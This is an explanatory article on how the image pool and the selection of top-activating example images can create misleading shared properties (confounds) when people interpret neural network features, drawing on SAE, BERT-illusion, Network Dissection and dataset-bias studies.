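# Confounds in the example images used to explain neural network features

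## How example images are chosen and what a confound is

Researchers often explain a part of an image-processing neural network by showing a small grid of photographs. They search a large collection of images for the ones to which that part responds most strongly, and show the top few. A reader looks for what the photographs have in common and assumes that the part detects it. If the grid shows twenty bicycles, the reader concludes that the part detects bicycles. But all twenty bicycles may also be at the same distance from the camera, in front of a white wall, and above the name of a shop. The grid alone often cannot show whether the part responds to the wall or the lettering. A confound is a property that the images share only because of how people collected and picked them, and to which that part of the network does not respond.

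### Features and activations

A vision network converts an image into numbers through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, each layer applies the same set of small detectors at every position of the image. A channel is one of these detectors applied across all positions, and a neuron is that detector at a single position. A vision transformer, which most recent studies examine, cuts the image into square patches and passes a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each patch from layer to layer. Any direction in the space of these vectors can also serve as a detector, because one can measure how far a patch's vector points in that direction.

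A *feature* can be a neuron, a channel or a direction. It only needs a strength that we can compute for any image or part of an image, and we call that number the feature's *activation*.

Single neurons are often awkward to use as features because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on how to picture what neurons respond to, shows one that responds to cat and fox faces and also to car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) also adopts this explanation.

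A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a second network that rewrites each patch's vector as a few active features out of a very large number. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this form, where $x$ is the vector for one patch and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

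Training penalises both the distance between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the sum of the entries of $f(x)$. The second penalty pushes most of those entries to zero. In their main example, $x$ has 768 entries and $f(x)$ has 24,576. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one SAE feature on one patch, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the original network. The reconstruction is never perfect, so an SAE feature describes a close copy of the network's activity rather than the activity itself. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) count this approximation error against SAEs in *DUNE*, a paper on splitting neurons without an SAE.

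An SAE produces thousands of unnamed features. A person or program has to work out what each one responds to, usually starting with example images.

### From image pool to printed grid

The procedure has hardly changed since 2013, except in its scale and in who or what judges the images. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) scored about ten million image regions with a single unit of a network, sorted them by score, removed overlapping near-duplicates, and displayed the top of the list to let the unit "speak for itself". *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) kept the top K images for each unit and had crowd workers name the concept. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) starts with 50,000 images from an image generator, puts the top 20 in a grid, and asks a vision-language model (a language model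 that also takes images) whether one visual concept explains them all.

To choose example images, a researcher starts with an image pool $D$, the set of images to search. The researcher runs every image in $D$ through the network and records the feature's activation at each position. For feature $i$ and image $x$, this gives an activation map with one number $a_{i,p}(x)$ for each position $p$.

A ranking needs one number per image, so some function $g$ has to reduce the map to a score:

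$$S_i(x) = g\big(\{a_{i,p}(x)\}_p\big)$$

Ferrando and colleagues describe the mean activation over positions as the typical choice. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, uses the strongest position in each image. The two methods can rank the same pool of images quite differently, because the mean favours images in which whatever activates the feature covers many patches, while the maximum can be high because of just one.

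Next comes the ranking itself. If $\tau_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th highest score in the pool, then, ties aside, the example images are

$$T_{i,k} = \{\,x \in D : S_i(x) \ge \tau_{i,k}\,\}$$

Ferrando and colleagues use $k = 5$. Bağcı and colleagues apply the same formula to positions instead of whole images, so one photograph can appear in the set several times, each time through a different patch.

The researcher then prepares the images for display. *D-Scope* crops one patch around the strongest position. Ferrando and colleagues keep the whole image and either overlay a heatmap of the activation or cover every patch where the feature is inactive. These methods all show the reader where the activation is high, which may not be where its cause is. In a vision transformer, every patch's vector takes in information from the rest of the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of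 Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found features whose strongest patches were not where the evidence that activated them was. They manually checked the first 100 SAE features in each layer of one network, and in the layer with the most such features, they made up about 14%.

Last, a person or a language model looks at the result and gives the feature a name.

### A sample with conditions attached

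The 2013 paper describes its grid as showing exactly which inputs a unit fires on. That is a little generous. What the reader gets is a sample of images that satisfy several conditions together: somebody put them in the pool, they scored above the cut-off, and nobody removed them afterwards. In symbols, the grid comes from

$$P\big(x \mid x \in D,\; S_i(x) \ge \tau_{i,k},\; x \text{ survived later picking}\big)$$

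and each condition can give the images a common look.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the middle condition as a truncation. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the feature's activation, then a search with threshold $m$ draws from

$$q_m(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[s(x) > m]}{P(s > m)}$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for images above the threshold and 0 for the rest. They prove that, among all distributions that put every image above the threshold, this one stays closest to $p$. For confounds the interesting part is what the formula leaves alone. It deletes the images below the cut-off and divides the remainder by a constant, so the survivors keep the proportions they had before. If seven in ten of the high-scoring images have a plain background in the source, then so will seven in ten of the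 images in the sample, on average, however little the feature has to do with backgrounds.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that a hard threshold selects many images that are only just above it, so a small shift in the threshold can change much of the sample. Their numerical check used a two-dimensional toy distribution, so it is less clear how much this matters for real grids.

In practice the pool stands in for $p$, and any pool has its own biases. Bağcı and colleagues note that the choice of pool determines which concepts anyone can find. Stevens and colleagues describe a feature that fired on pictures of Brazil but whose top images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, were lamps. Later selection is harder to trace because papers seldom report it. *Feature Visualization* does report it, in a caption under a row of example images that describes the directions shown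 as "hand-picked for interpretability".

Bayes' rule shows why a common look is ambiguous evidence. Let $r$ be some property of an image, such as a plain background, and let $A$ be the event that the image scores above the cut-off. Within the pool,

$$\frac{P(r \mid A)}{P(\neg r \mid A)} = \frac{P(r)}{P(\neg r)} \times \frac{P(A \mid r)}{P(A \mid \neg r)}$$

The left side is the property's odds in the grid, and the first factor on the right is its odds in the pool. The second factor is large if the feature responds to plain backgrounds, and equally large if it responds to something else that tends to come with them in this pool.

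### Content, presentation and confound

The *content* of an image is what it depicts, such as a bicycle or a face. A *presentation property* is an aspect of how the image shows its content, such as the distance, the position in the frame, the crop, the background, a border, lettering or a watermark. The distinction is not always clear. For example, the name over a shop door is a presentation property if the picture is of a bicycle, but it is content if the picture is of the shop.

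A feature *responds to* a property if changing only that property of the image would change the feature's activation. A *confound* is a property that the example images share because of how people collected or picked them, but that the feature does not respond to.

Suppose a feature's example images are twenty bicycles, each in the centre of a plain background. The feature may respond to bicycles, whatever surrounds them. It may respond to any object in the centre of a plain background, and the examples are bicycles because most such objects in the image pool are. Or it may respond to the combination, either because it needs both or because a plain background raises its activation for a bicycle. The background is a confound only in the first case. In the other two, it is part of what the feature responds to, and a description that omits it is wrong.

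Some features do seem to respond to presentation. In 2021 OpenAI reported that some neurons in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, respond to art styles and that one responds to signs of digital alteration. Ferrando and colleagues show an SAE feature for blurred, out-of-focus backgrounds and another for converging lines of perspective, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Lettering can also be part of what a feature responds to. OpenAI's best-known example is a neuron that responds to pictures of a spider, to the comic-book character Spider-Man and to the written word "spider".

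Features that respond to backgrounds are easy to misname, because people (and language models) look at the object first. Ferrando and colleagues compared two ways of naming SAE features. One used the top images. The other added the feature's direction to the network's activity while the input was a blank white image, then asked the attached language model what it saw. For one feature, the top images gave a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, while the blank-image method gave a dense cluster of thin branches. The bird had only appeared alongside the branches. In the image encoder of Google's Gemma 3, naming from heatmapped top images mistook a background for an animal in 125 of the 300 features on which the two methods differed most (41.7%, although the paper's table prints 47.7%). With the inactive patches covered, the count was 23. Because the 300 were the most extreme disagreements,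 neither count gives a rate for features in general, but the difference suggests that much of the error came from seeing what surrounded the active region. The confound here was the animal, so a confound can come from an image's content and not only from how the image is presented.

A feature can depend jointly on two things. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass. Han and colleagues report a feature they label "Despair", which fires only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear in the same image. In both cases the two things are image content, but by analogy, one of them could plausibly be a camera distance or a background.

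How the feature came to depend on the property does not affect this classification. Suppose a network trained on shop catalogues has a bicycle feature that responds only to bicycles on a white background. This may well be a defect caused by the catalogues, but the example images show the dependence correctly, and a description that left out the white background would be less accurate. Bias in the training data changes the feature itself, whereas bias in the pool changes only what a reader concludes about it. The two are easy to confuse because the same dataset is often used for both. Stevens and colleagues, for instance, trained their SAEs on ImageNet and also took their example images from it, so any habit of its photographers could have affected the features, the grids or both.

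### The bicycle pool

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a pool holds 100,000 images, of which 1,000 show bicycles. In 700 of these, the bicycle is centred against a plain background. Of the other 99,000 images, 5% (4,950) have the same framing and background. The pool therefore contains 5,650 such pictures, or 5.65%.

Suppose a feature responds only to bicycles, and neither its activation nor the image score depends on how the photographer framed them. Its top 20 images will in effect be a random draw from the 1,000 bicycle pictures. About 14 of them will have the subject centred on a plain background, compared with about one (1.13) in a random draw of 20 from the whole pool. The odds formula gives the same result. The odds of the property in the pool are 5,650 to 94,350, or about 0.06, and a picture with the property is about 39 times as likely to show a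 bicycle as a picture without it. Multiplying the two gives 2.33, or odds of 14 to 6.

A statistical test comparing the grid with the whole pool would make the confound more misleading. If each picture in the grid had a 5.65% chance of showing a centred object on a plain background, the probability of 14 or more in 20 would be less than one in a trillion. A researcher would confidently reject chance and might wrongly conclude that the feature responds to plain backgrounds. Comparing the grid with the 70% rate among bicycle pictures would help, but this requires knowing which pictures in the pool show bicycles.

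Other features, searched for in the same pool, would give these grids:

| The feature responds to | Bicycles in the top 20 | Centred on a plain background in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles only | 20 | about 14 |
| Any centred object on a plain background | about 2.5 | 20 |
| Bicycles, but only when centred on a plain background | 20 | 20 |

The middle row is easy to recognise because most of its pictures show no bicycle. The other two are harder to tell apart than they look. A random draw of 20 bicycle pictures contains 17 or more with the plain background about one time in ten. A feature that responds to all bicycles, but somewhat more strongly to those on plain backgrounds, could produce any number between 14 and 20, so a grid with 17 fits either explanation.

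Even these differences would disappear if all 1,000 bicycle pictures were centred on a plain background and no other picture in the pool were framed that way. The table would then show 20 bicycles and 20 plain backgrounds in the top 20 for every feature. Enlarging the grid would not help until it held more than 1,000 pictures and so included some without bicycles. To tell the features apart, a researcher would need images that the pool does not contain, such as a bicycle in a busy street or a teapot against a white wall.

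## How the choice of image pool changes the apparent meaning

A researcher who distrusts one image pool can search another. Suppose a feature's top images in the first pool show bicycles against plain backgrounds, while the bicycles in the second pool stand in busy streets. If bicycles still rank at the top, with activations as high as before, the plain backgrounds were probably a confound. If other images rank highest, the first description may have been wrong, or the second pool may contain little of what the feature responds to. The clearest demonstration of how much the pool can matter comes from text, where the procedure is the same but the pool holds sentences instead of photographs.

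### One neuron in four collections of sentences

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they took one vector of 768 numbers from the model's last layer. They treated each entry as a neuron, sorted the sentences by its value, and read the top ten.

One comparison of the top-ranked sentences for neuron 221 used four pools of text: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other samples of Wikipedia text, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. The top Quora questions asked what a song by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash means. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described someone taking a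 document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who had seen only one of these lists could have confidently named the neuron, but the name would have depended on which list they saw.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron. Others were the top ten for a random direction, which is a mixture of all 768 entries with random weights. The rest were ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus the sentences came from but not whether the sentences were top or random ones.

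| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The 14% for random sentences understates how readily people saw patterns. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one annotator saw a pattern in the unrelated sentences. These patterns were weaker, covering about five of the ten sentences on average, compared with about seven for neurons and random directions.

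Each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora, but the number of neurons included in this average is unclear. The paper describes its sample as 25 neurons. The counts for the separate corpora also add up to 25, so most of those neurons cannot have had a set from every corpus in the table.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language. The sentence vectors from the four corpora lie in mostly separate regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space, so a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

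This explains why the patterns differ between corpora. The researchers attribute the existence of the patterns to what they call local semantic coherence, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences at the edge of a region are often close together, so they resemble each other. A reader then sees a theme shared by sentences in that neighbourhood, even though the neuron may have no particular connection with it.

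They tested this by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. The overlap between the two sets of distances, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). The difference is unlikely to be chance, but both scores are close to zero, so the paper's conclusion that the patterns arise mainly from neighbourhoods seems stronger than these numbers support.

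The remaining cause is the annotators themselves. One of the six found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper about a different illusion in language models, instead attributes the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity. If that is right, neuron 221 does respond to song titles, dated events and people taking things out of their coats, and a description listing all three would be good. If the patterns come from neighbourhoods, the same description would list three coincidences. The top-ten lists look the same in both cases, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations.

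Some responses in the BERT study did carry over between corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% by chance. In all four corpora, 1.9% passed, which is still far more than chance would produce. The words that passed most often were ones like "can", "is" and "that". A neuron whose top ten sentences are about pop songs might therefore have its most dependable connection with the word "can", which a reader would be unlikely to guess from those sentences.

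### What a coherent grid is worth

Researchers have some reason to expect a neuron to detect something, but much less reason to expect a random direction to, because nothing in the network's training favored that direction. Yet annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons.

A coherent top ten is evidence that a neuron detects one particular thing only if coherent top tens are more common among real detectors than among directions that detect nothing in particular. If neurons stand for the first group and random directions for the second, the rates are 0.80 and 0.82, a ratio of about 0.98. Multiplying any prior odds by 0.98 barely changes them. With so few sets, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment cannot exclude a modest advantage for neurons, but it does exclude the common assumption that a clear theme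 is strong evidence on its own.

Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random ones, so sorting by activation does bring similar sentences together. This coherence reflects how the network arranges its inputs, but it doesn't show whether the particular neuron used for sorting has a meaning of its own.

How far this extends to images is uncertain. BERT's "neurons" here are entries of an output vector, and one entry may differ little from a mixture of several. A channel in a convolutional network has its own weights and cut-off, and an SAE feature comes from training that favors sparse directions, so either might stand out more from random directions than BERT's neurons did. Testing this takes little work. A researcher can make image grids for random directions in the same layer, mix them with the real ones, and have annotators judge them without knowing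 which is which.

### One scene classifier and two image pools

For images, the closest experiment compares labels instead of grids. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used several methods to explain a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It applied each method twice, once with the ADE20k pool of 19,733 images and once with the Pascal pool of 10,103. People had marked the objects and parts in both pools.

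One of the methods, Network Dissection, gives a neuron the label whose marked regions overlap most with the regions where the neuron is strongly active. The score is the shared area divided by the total area that either one covers, and the usual threshold for a match is 0.04. In this network, 123 neurons passed the threshold in both pools. Of these, 60 (49%) received very different labels according to the main text, or 69 (56%) according to the appendix, which lists them. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" in ADE20k and "horse" in Pascal, and neuron 257 was labeled "tent" in one pool and "bus" in the other. Many of the rest received labels with roughly the same meaning, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

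Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether polysemantic neurons could explain the disagreement by looking for neurons that passed the threshold for both labels, and found only seven among the 69. This check is weaker than it looks because the two pools name some objects differently. A bus is an "autobus" in ADE20k, a train is a "railroad train" and an airplane is a "plane". Of the 69 neurons, 18 have bus, train or airplane as their Pascal label, and all 18 have a score of zero for that label in ADE20k. Those labels probably did not exist in ADE20k, in which case the zeros are not evidence about whether the neurons respond to buses, trains or airplanes.

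This experiment changed both the images and the list of words available to describe them. A grid of example images needs no such list, so the result doesn't show that half of the grids would change with the pool.

Another method uses a *concept vector*, a direction in the network's activity that separates images with some concept from images without it. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers trained one vector on each image pool. The vectors separated the images well in both pools, but the two vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their average cosine similarity, the standard measure, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is given as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the table. The 32 values in the appendix have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the figure in the text is most likely the median, mislabeled as the mean. The highest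 value is 0.267, for "ceiling", and three are slightly negative.

That is strikingly low, but the change of pool may not fully explain it. Many different directions in a space with several hundred dimensions can separate pictures with ceilings from pictures without, so two classifiers trained on separate halves of the same pool would also differ somewhat. The paper reports no such control, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the change of pool.

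### How base rates alter a grid

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the pools contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The difference is smaller for chairs, their other example in the main text, which appear in 13.5% of Pascal's images and 16.7% of ADE20k's. When they explained the network's "corn field" predictions as a weighted sum of concepts, "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

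The odds formula for grids shows what such a difference could do to example images. Suppose, to invent a number, that a picture with a dog is 50 times as likely to score above the cut-off as a picture without one, and that this holds in both pools. The odds of a dog in each picture of the grid are then

$$\text{Pascal: } \frac{0.12}{0.88}\times 50 \approx 6.8, \qquad \text{ADE20k: } \frac{0.005}{0.995}\times 50 \approx 0.25$$

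In a grid of 20 images, this comes to about 17 dogs with Pascal and about four with ADE20k. A reader who saw the Pascal grid would call the feature a dog detector, while a reader who saw the ADE20k grid would look for another theme because most of the pictures show something else. The feature and its response to dogs are the same in both cases.

The two pools also differ in framing. According to the paper's appendix, Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room around them, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A feature that responds to beds could therefore have close views in one grid and wide views in the other. This could create a framing confound, but the evidence is a few random images per scene, and the researchers did not measure how the difference affected any neuron's label.

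### The dispute over which pool to use

Based on these results, Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets, while Ramaswamy and colleagues advise them to choose a pool whose distribution is similar to that of the network's training data. It is difficult to do both properly. Pools that all resemble the training data also resemble each other, so repeating the search across them is a weak test of the interpretation.

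Advice on which image pool to use differs because researchers use the images to answer different questions. A pool similar to the training data shows what a feature picks out among the kinds of images the network learned from. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) chose their images for this reason in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. An activation atlas is a map of what a whole layer represents. To make one, they ran a million images from ImageNet's training set through a network trained on ImageNet and recorded the layer's activity at one random position in each image as a vector. They arranged these vectors on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into cells, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated a picture to represent each average.

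An activation atlas can only contain activity that occurs in the sampled images. The people in the atlas made by Carter and colleagues have a uniform skin colour, for example, which the researchers suspect reflects the training data. They say that the sample has to come from the distribution of interest, and they used training images because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognise. They also suggest feeding a trained network an unfamiliar dataset and using the atlas to learn what the dataset contains. An atlas can therefore describe either the network or the image pool, depending on which the researcher already knows.

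Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated how well each image pool matches the scene classifier's training data. They kept the classifier's internal features but replaced its last layer with a new one, trained only on images from the pool to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. By this measure, ADE20k is closer to the training data, though still not a close match.

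An image pool that resembles the training data has the same coincidences, so it may lack the images, such as bicycles in busy streets, that could expose a confound.

Searching several different pools tests whether the description holds for images other than those that suggested it. This test is more useful for finding confounds, because a habit of one group of photographers is unlikely to appear in every pool. However, every pool has a top 20, even if it contains nothing that the feature responds to strongly. The feature for Brazil whose top ImageNet images were lamps is a likely example. Comparing only the names would suggest that the feature had changed its meaning, when the lamps may just have had the highest activations in a pool where all the activations were weak. Readers need to see the activations beside the images to tell the difference. If the highest activation in the second pool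 is well below the cut-off in the first, the second grid is little evidence of what the feature responds to most strongly.

One compromise is to combine the pools into a single varied one. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that this may avoid the illusion in language models. They searched 10,000 passages from The Pile, a collection that includes books, code and academic papers. For each of 50 cases, the top passages came from at least two parts of the collection, and most often from four. The neurons they studied each promote one particular next word, so they probably behave more consistently than most. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron whose highest activations all occur in one kind of text could still mislead researchers.

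The BERT results suggest that merging pools would often hide a conflict between them. For each neuron and each pair of corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of the top ten activations in one corpus with the range in the other. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus outranked all ten from the other, so the top ten of a merged pool would have come from a single corpus, and the reader would have seen one clear pattern. It is safer to keep the pools separate and print a grid for each.

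Similar example images from two pools are stronger evidence of what a feature responds to when the pools differ more. If both pools consist of web photographs with the subject in the middle, both grids will show centred subjects whether or not centring matters to the feature.

### Resampling is not a change of pool

Statistical guarantees for feature labels can give false comfort here. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how far a label's score on a pool can be from its true score. They treat the neuron as a yes-or-no signal and the concept as another, and one of their scores is simply how often the two agree. If $D$ is a pool of independent random draws from some distribution, and $C$ is the list of candidate concepts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every concept's score on the pool is within

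$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2|D|}}$$

of its score on the whole distribution. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2.3 percentage points.

The result holds for SAE features as well as neurons, but the "true" score is the score on the distribution that the pool came from. A large enough sample of Pascal-like images, sleeping dogs included, gives a precise score only for Pascal-like images. Yan and colleagues themselves warn of a chest X-ray network with a neuron that seems to represent cloudy areas in the lung but actually responds to markings added by a particular hospital. If that hospital treats many patients with cloudy lungs and marks all its X-rays, more X-rays from the same source will not expose the mistake.

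Their analysis does show another way base rates matter. A different score measures the chance that a picture with the concept activates the neuron more than a picture without it, and this score's margin of error grows as the concept becomes rarer. With the figures for dogs given above, the margin would be about 3.3 times as wide in ADE20k as in Pascal, even though ADE20k has nearly twice as many images. A label for a rare concept can therefore change between pools partly because of noise.

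Yan and colleagues estimate how stable a label is with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the images already in hand and so measures noise within one pool. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) treats this kind of noise and a change of dataset as separate problems, with a check for each. The paper is about neurons chosen because they help a classifier predict hallucination. The first check repeats the selection on at least five resampled training sets, and it is a concern if the chosen neurons overlap by less than 0.7 on average (1 means identical sets). The second repeats the selection on different datasets and models, and it is a concern if the overlap is close to zero. A selection could pass the resampling check and still fail when the dataset changes.

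### Do SAE features keep their meaning?

An SAE complicates the advice about training-like pools because it has training data of its own. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activity of DINOv3, a large vision transformer, on ImageNet pictures, and then applied them to ADE20K. In their basic SAE, the reconstruction error rose from 0.166 on ImageNet to 0.211 on ADE20K, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average vector. The features therefore described the network's activity somewhat less accurately on ADE20K than on ImageNet.

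Many of the features still matched something in the new pool. For each object class in ADE20K, Beattie and colleagues looked for the feature that best picked it out. They scored the match by average precision, which approaches 1 when the patches showing that class rank above the others on that feature. For 26% of the classes, some feature scored 0.3 or more. An SAE variant that learns general features before specific ones raised this to 40%. The SAE had never seen ADE20K's labels, so this is decent evidence that some features pick out real kinds of object in a pool they did not come from.

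The score does not show that features keep their meaning, because the search starts with a class and finds the best of 16,384 features for it. Testing that would require naming a feature from its ImageNet grid and checking whether the name still fits in ADE20K. Features whose names would fail that check do not lower the score as long as other features do well.

As with BERT's lists, the top image patches in the same experiment could be coherent but uninformative. The baseline grouped the network's vectors into 16,384 clusters using k-means, a standard clustering method. Among the 16 highest-scoring patches, 79.5% showed the matching class for the clusters, compared with 74.8% for the SAE features. Over the whole ranking, the clusters did far worse, with a mean average precision of 0.031 compared with 0.224. This may be partly because each cluster is small and covers only a fraction of a class.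 Even so, anyone judging the two methods by their top 16 patches would have wrongly preferred the clusters.

Researchers have also tested whether SAE features remain useful on unfamiliar data, which is a related but easier standard to meet. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features fitted on ImageNet with DINOv2, an earlier version of the same network, perform competitively on test images from a different distribution. Features can support good predictions on those images even if several of them have misleading names.

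*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found a text feature that failed to carry over to new data, which made a classifier that used it fail too. The study also had a language model rank features by how relevant their descriptions sounded, then built classifiers from the top few. On two datasets, using only the top-ranked feature instead of eight improved performance on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These results, which the study calls preliminary, suggest that some of the discarded features had been useful only because of accidental patterns in the original data.

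None of these studies follows individual vision SAE features from one image pool to another and compares how readers would label them. That comparison would require two pools with the same content but different photographic habits, image grids from each pool with the activations printed beside them, and annotators who do not know which pool they are looking at. ADE20k and Pascal come close to being such a pair for beds and bedrooms, but dogs make up 0.5% of one pool and 12% of the other, so a researcher would first have to add dog images to the pool that has fewer.

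## Camera distance, position and background as confounds

People photograph beetles from close up and cathedrals from farther away, and they usually put the subject in the middle of the frame. A feature that responds only to content can therefore have example images that share a camera distance, a position or a background.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, call these photographic habits capture bias. They describe placing the object in the centre as the best-known form, and add that almost all the mugs in a Google image search had the handle on the right. They also cropped pictures from five datasets to show only a car, and trained a classifier to tell which dataset each car came from. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and PASCAL had cars from unusual angles. A feature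 that responds to cars could therefore seem to prefer side views if its example images came from Caltech-101, and racing cars if they came from ImageNet.

### How subject and framing become linked

For *Recognizing Image Style* (2013), Karayev, Trentacoste and colleagues collected 80,000 Flickr photographs, 4,000 for each of 20 visual styles, to train style classifiers. The photographs came from Flickr groups, whose members collect pictures of one kind under a stated rule. Some of the styles are camera techniques, such as Macro (extreme close-ups) and Long Exposure (keeping the shutter open long enough for moving things to blur). The researchers then ran classifiers for 20 kinds of object on the photographs and correlated the outputs with the style labels. Macro was strongly correlated with animals, and Long Exposure was often associated with vehicles.

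If a feature's example images are mostly close-ups of animals, the feature could be responding to either the animals or the close-up framing.

The correlations may be somewhat too high, because object classifiers labelled the animals rather than people. The classifiers were trained on PASCAL photographs, whose animal classes are birds and five kinds of mammal. A classifier that had learned to associate blurred greenery with animals would detect animals in Macro pictures that contained none. But the researchers also looked at the photographs and saw many bright flowers, insects and birds, often against vivid green.

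In the same study, a description of each photograph built from thousands of object classifiers predicted its style almost as well as the best single method. Its average precision was 0.328, compared with 0.336 for the best method and 0.052 for guessing. This suggests that you can infer much about how someone took a photograph from what it shows, although the description also drew on low-level patterns such as edges, not just content.

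Individual photographers can create the link too. In *Machine Learning Based Analysis of Finnish World War II Photographers* (2019), Chumachenko, Männistö and colleagues ran object detectors on 59,021 pictures by 23 army photographers. They measured framing by the largest box the detectors drew around a person. A picture was a close-up if this box filled more than 65% of it, an overall shot if it filled less than 10%, and a medium shot in between.

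One photographer, Kalle Sjöblom, had people in 98% of his pictures, along with many chairs and neckties, which suggests formal indoor events. He also took the smallest share of overall shots. Vilho Uomala, who took one of the two largest shares of overall shots, had people in 84% of his pictures and few chairs. If Sjöblom supplied most of the neckties in an image pool, a necktie feature's examples would mostly show people at fairly close range, whether or not distance affected the feature. The pattern has exceptions, such as Väinö Hollming, who worked largely outdoors and photographed many skiers but took few overall shots.

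### What a network can tell from framing

Networks can detect framing, so readers cannot safely treat all shared framing in a grid as a confound. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, trained a network to tell cropped photographs from uncropped ones. They took about 700,000 uncropped pictures from Flickr and cropped half of them at random, keeping between 50% and 90% of each side's length. Every crop touched an edge of the original picture. They also resized the images at random so that the network could not use size as a clue.

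The network had two parts. One took a thumbnail of the whole picture as input, and the other took 16 small squares at full resolution. Together they were right 86% of the time on Flickr pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Sixteen people who judged 100 of the pictures were right 67% of the time.

The full-resolution squares contain traces of the lens. Many lenses magnify green light slightly differently from red and blue, which leaves coloured fringes that vary with distance from the lens's centre. A network given only one square could pick its original position out of 16 about 21% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. These traces are usually too faint for a person to notice in a printed grid.

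The thumbnail network probably could not detect the fringes, yet it was right 79% of the time. It had to rely on composition and perspective, such as a face that the picture's edge cuts in half. These cues work only because photographers are predictable. The researchers tested this by taking pictures that broke the usual conventions. The thumbnail network was right on 72% of upright pictures, 58% of tilted ones and 54% of pictures of textures. The last two figures are close to chance. Each set had between 15 and 127 pictures, so small differences between them mean little.

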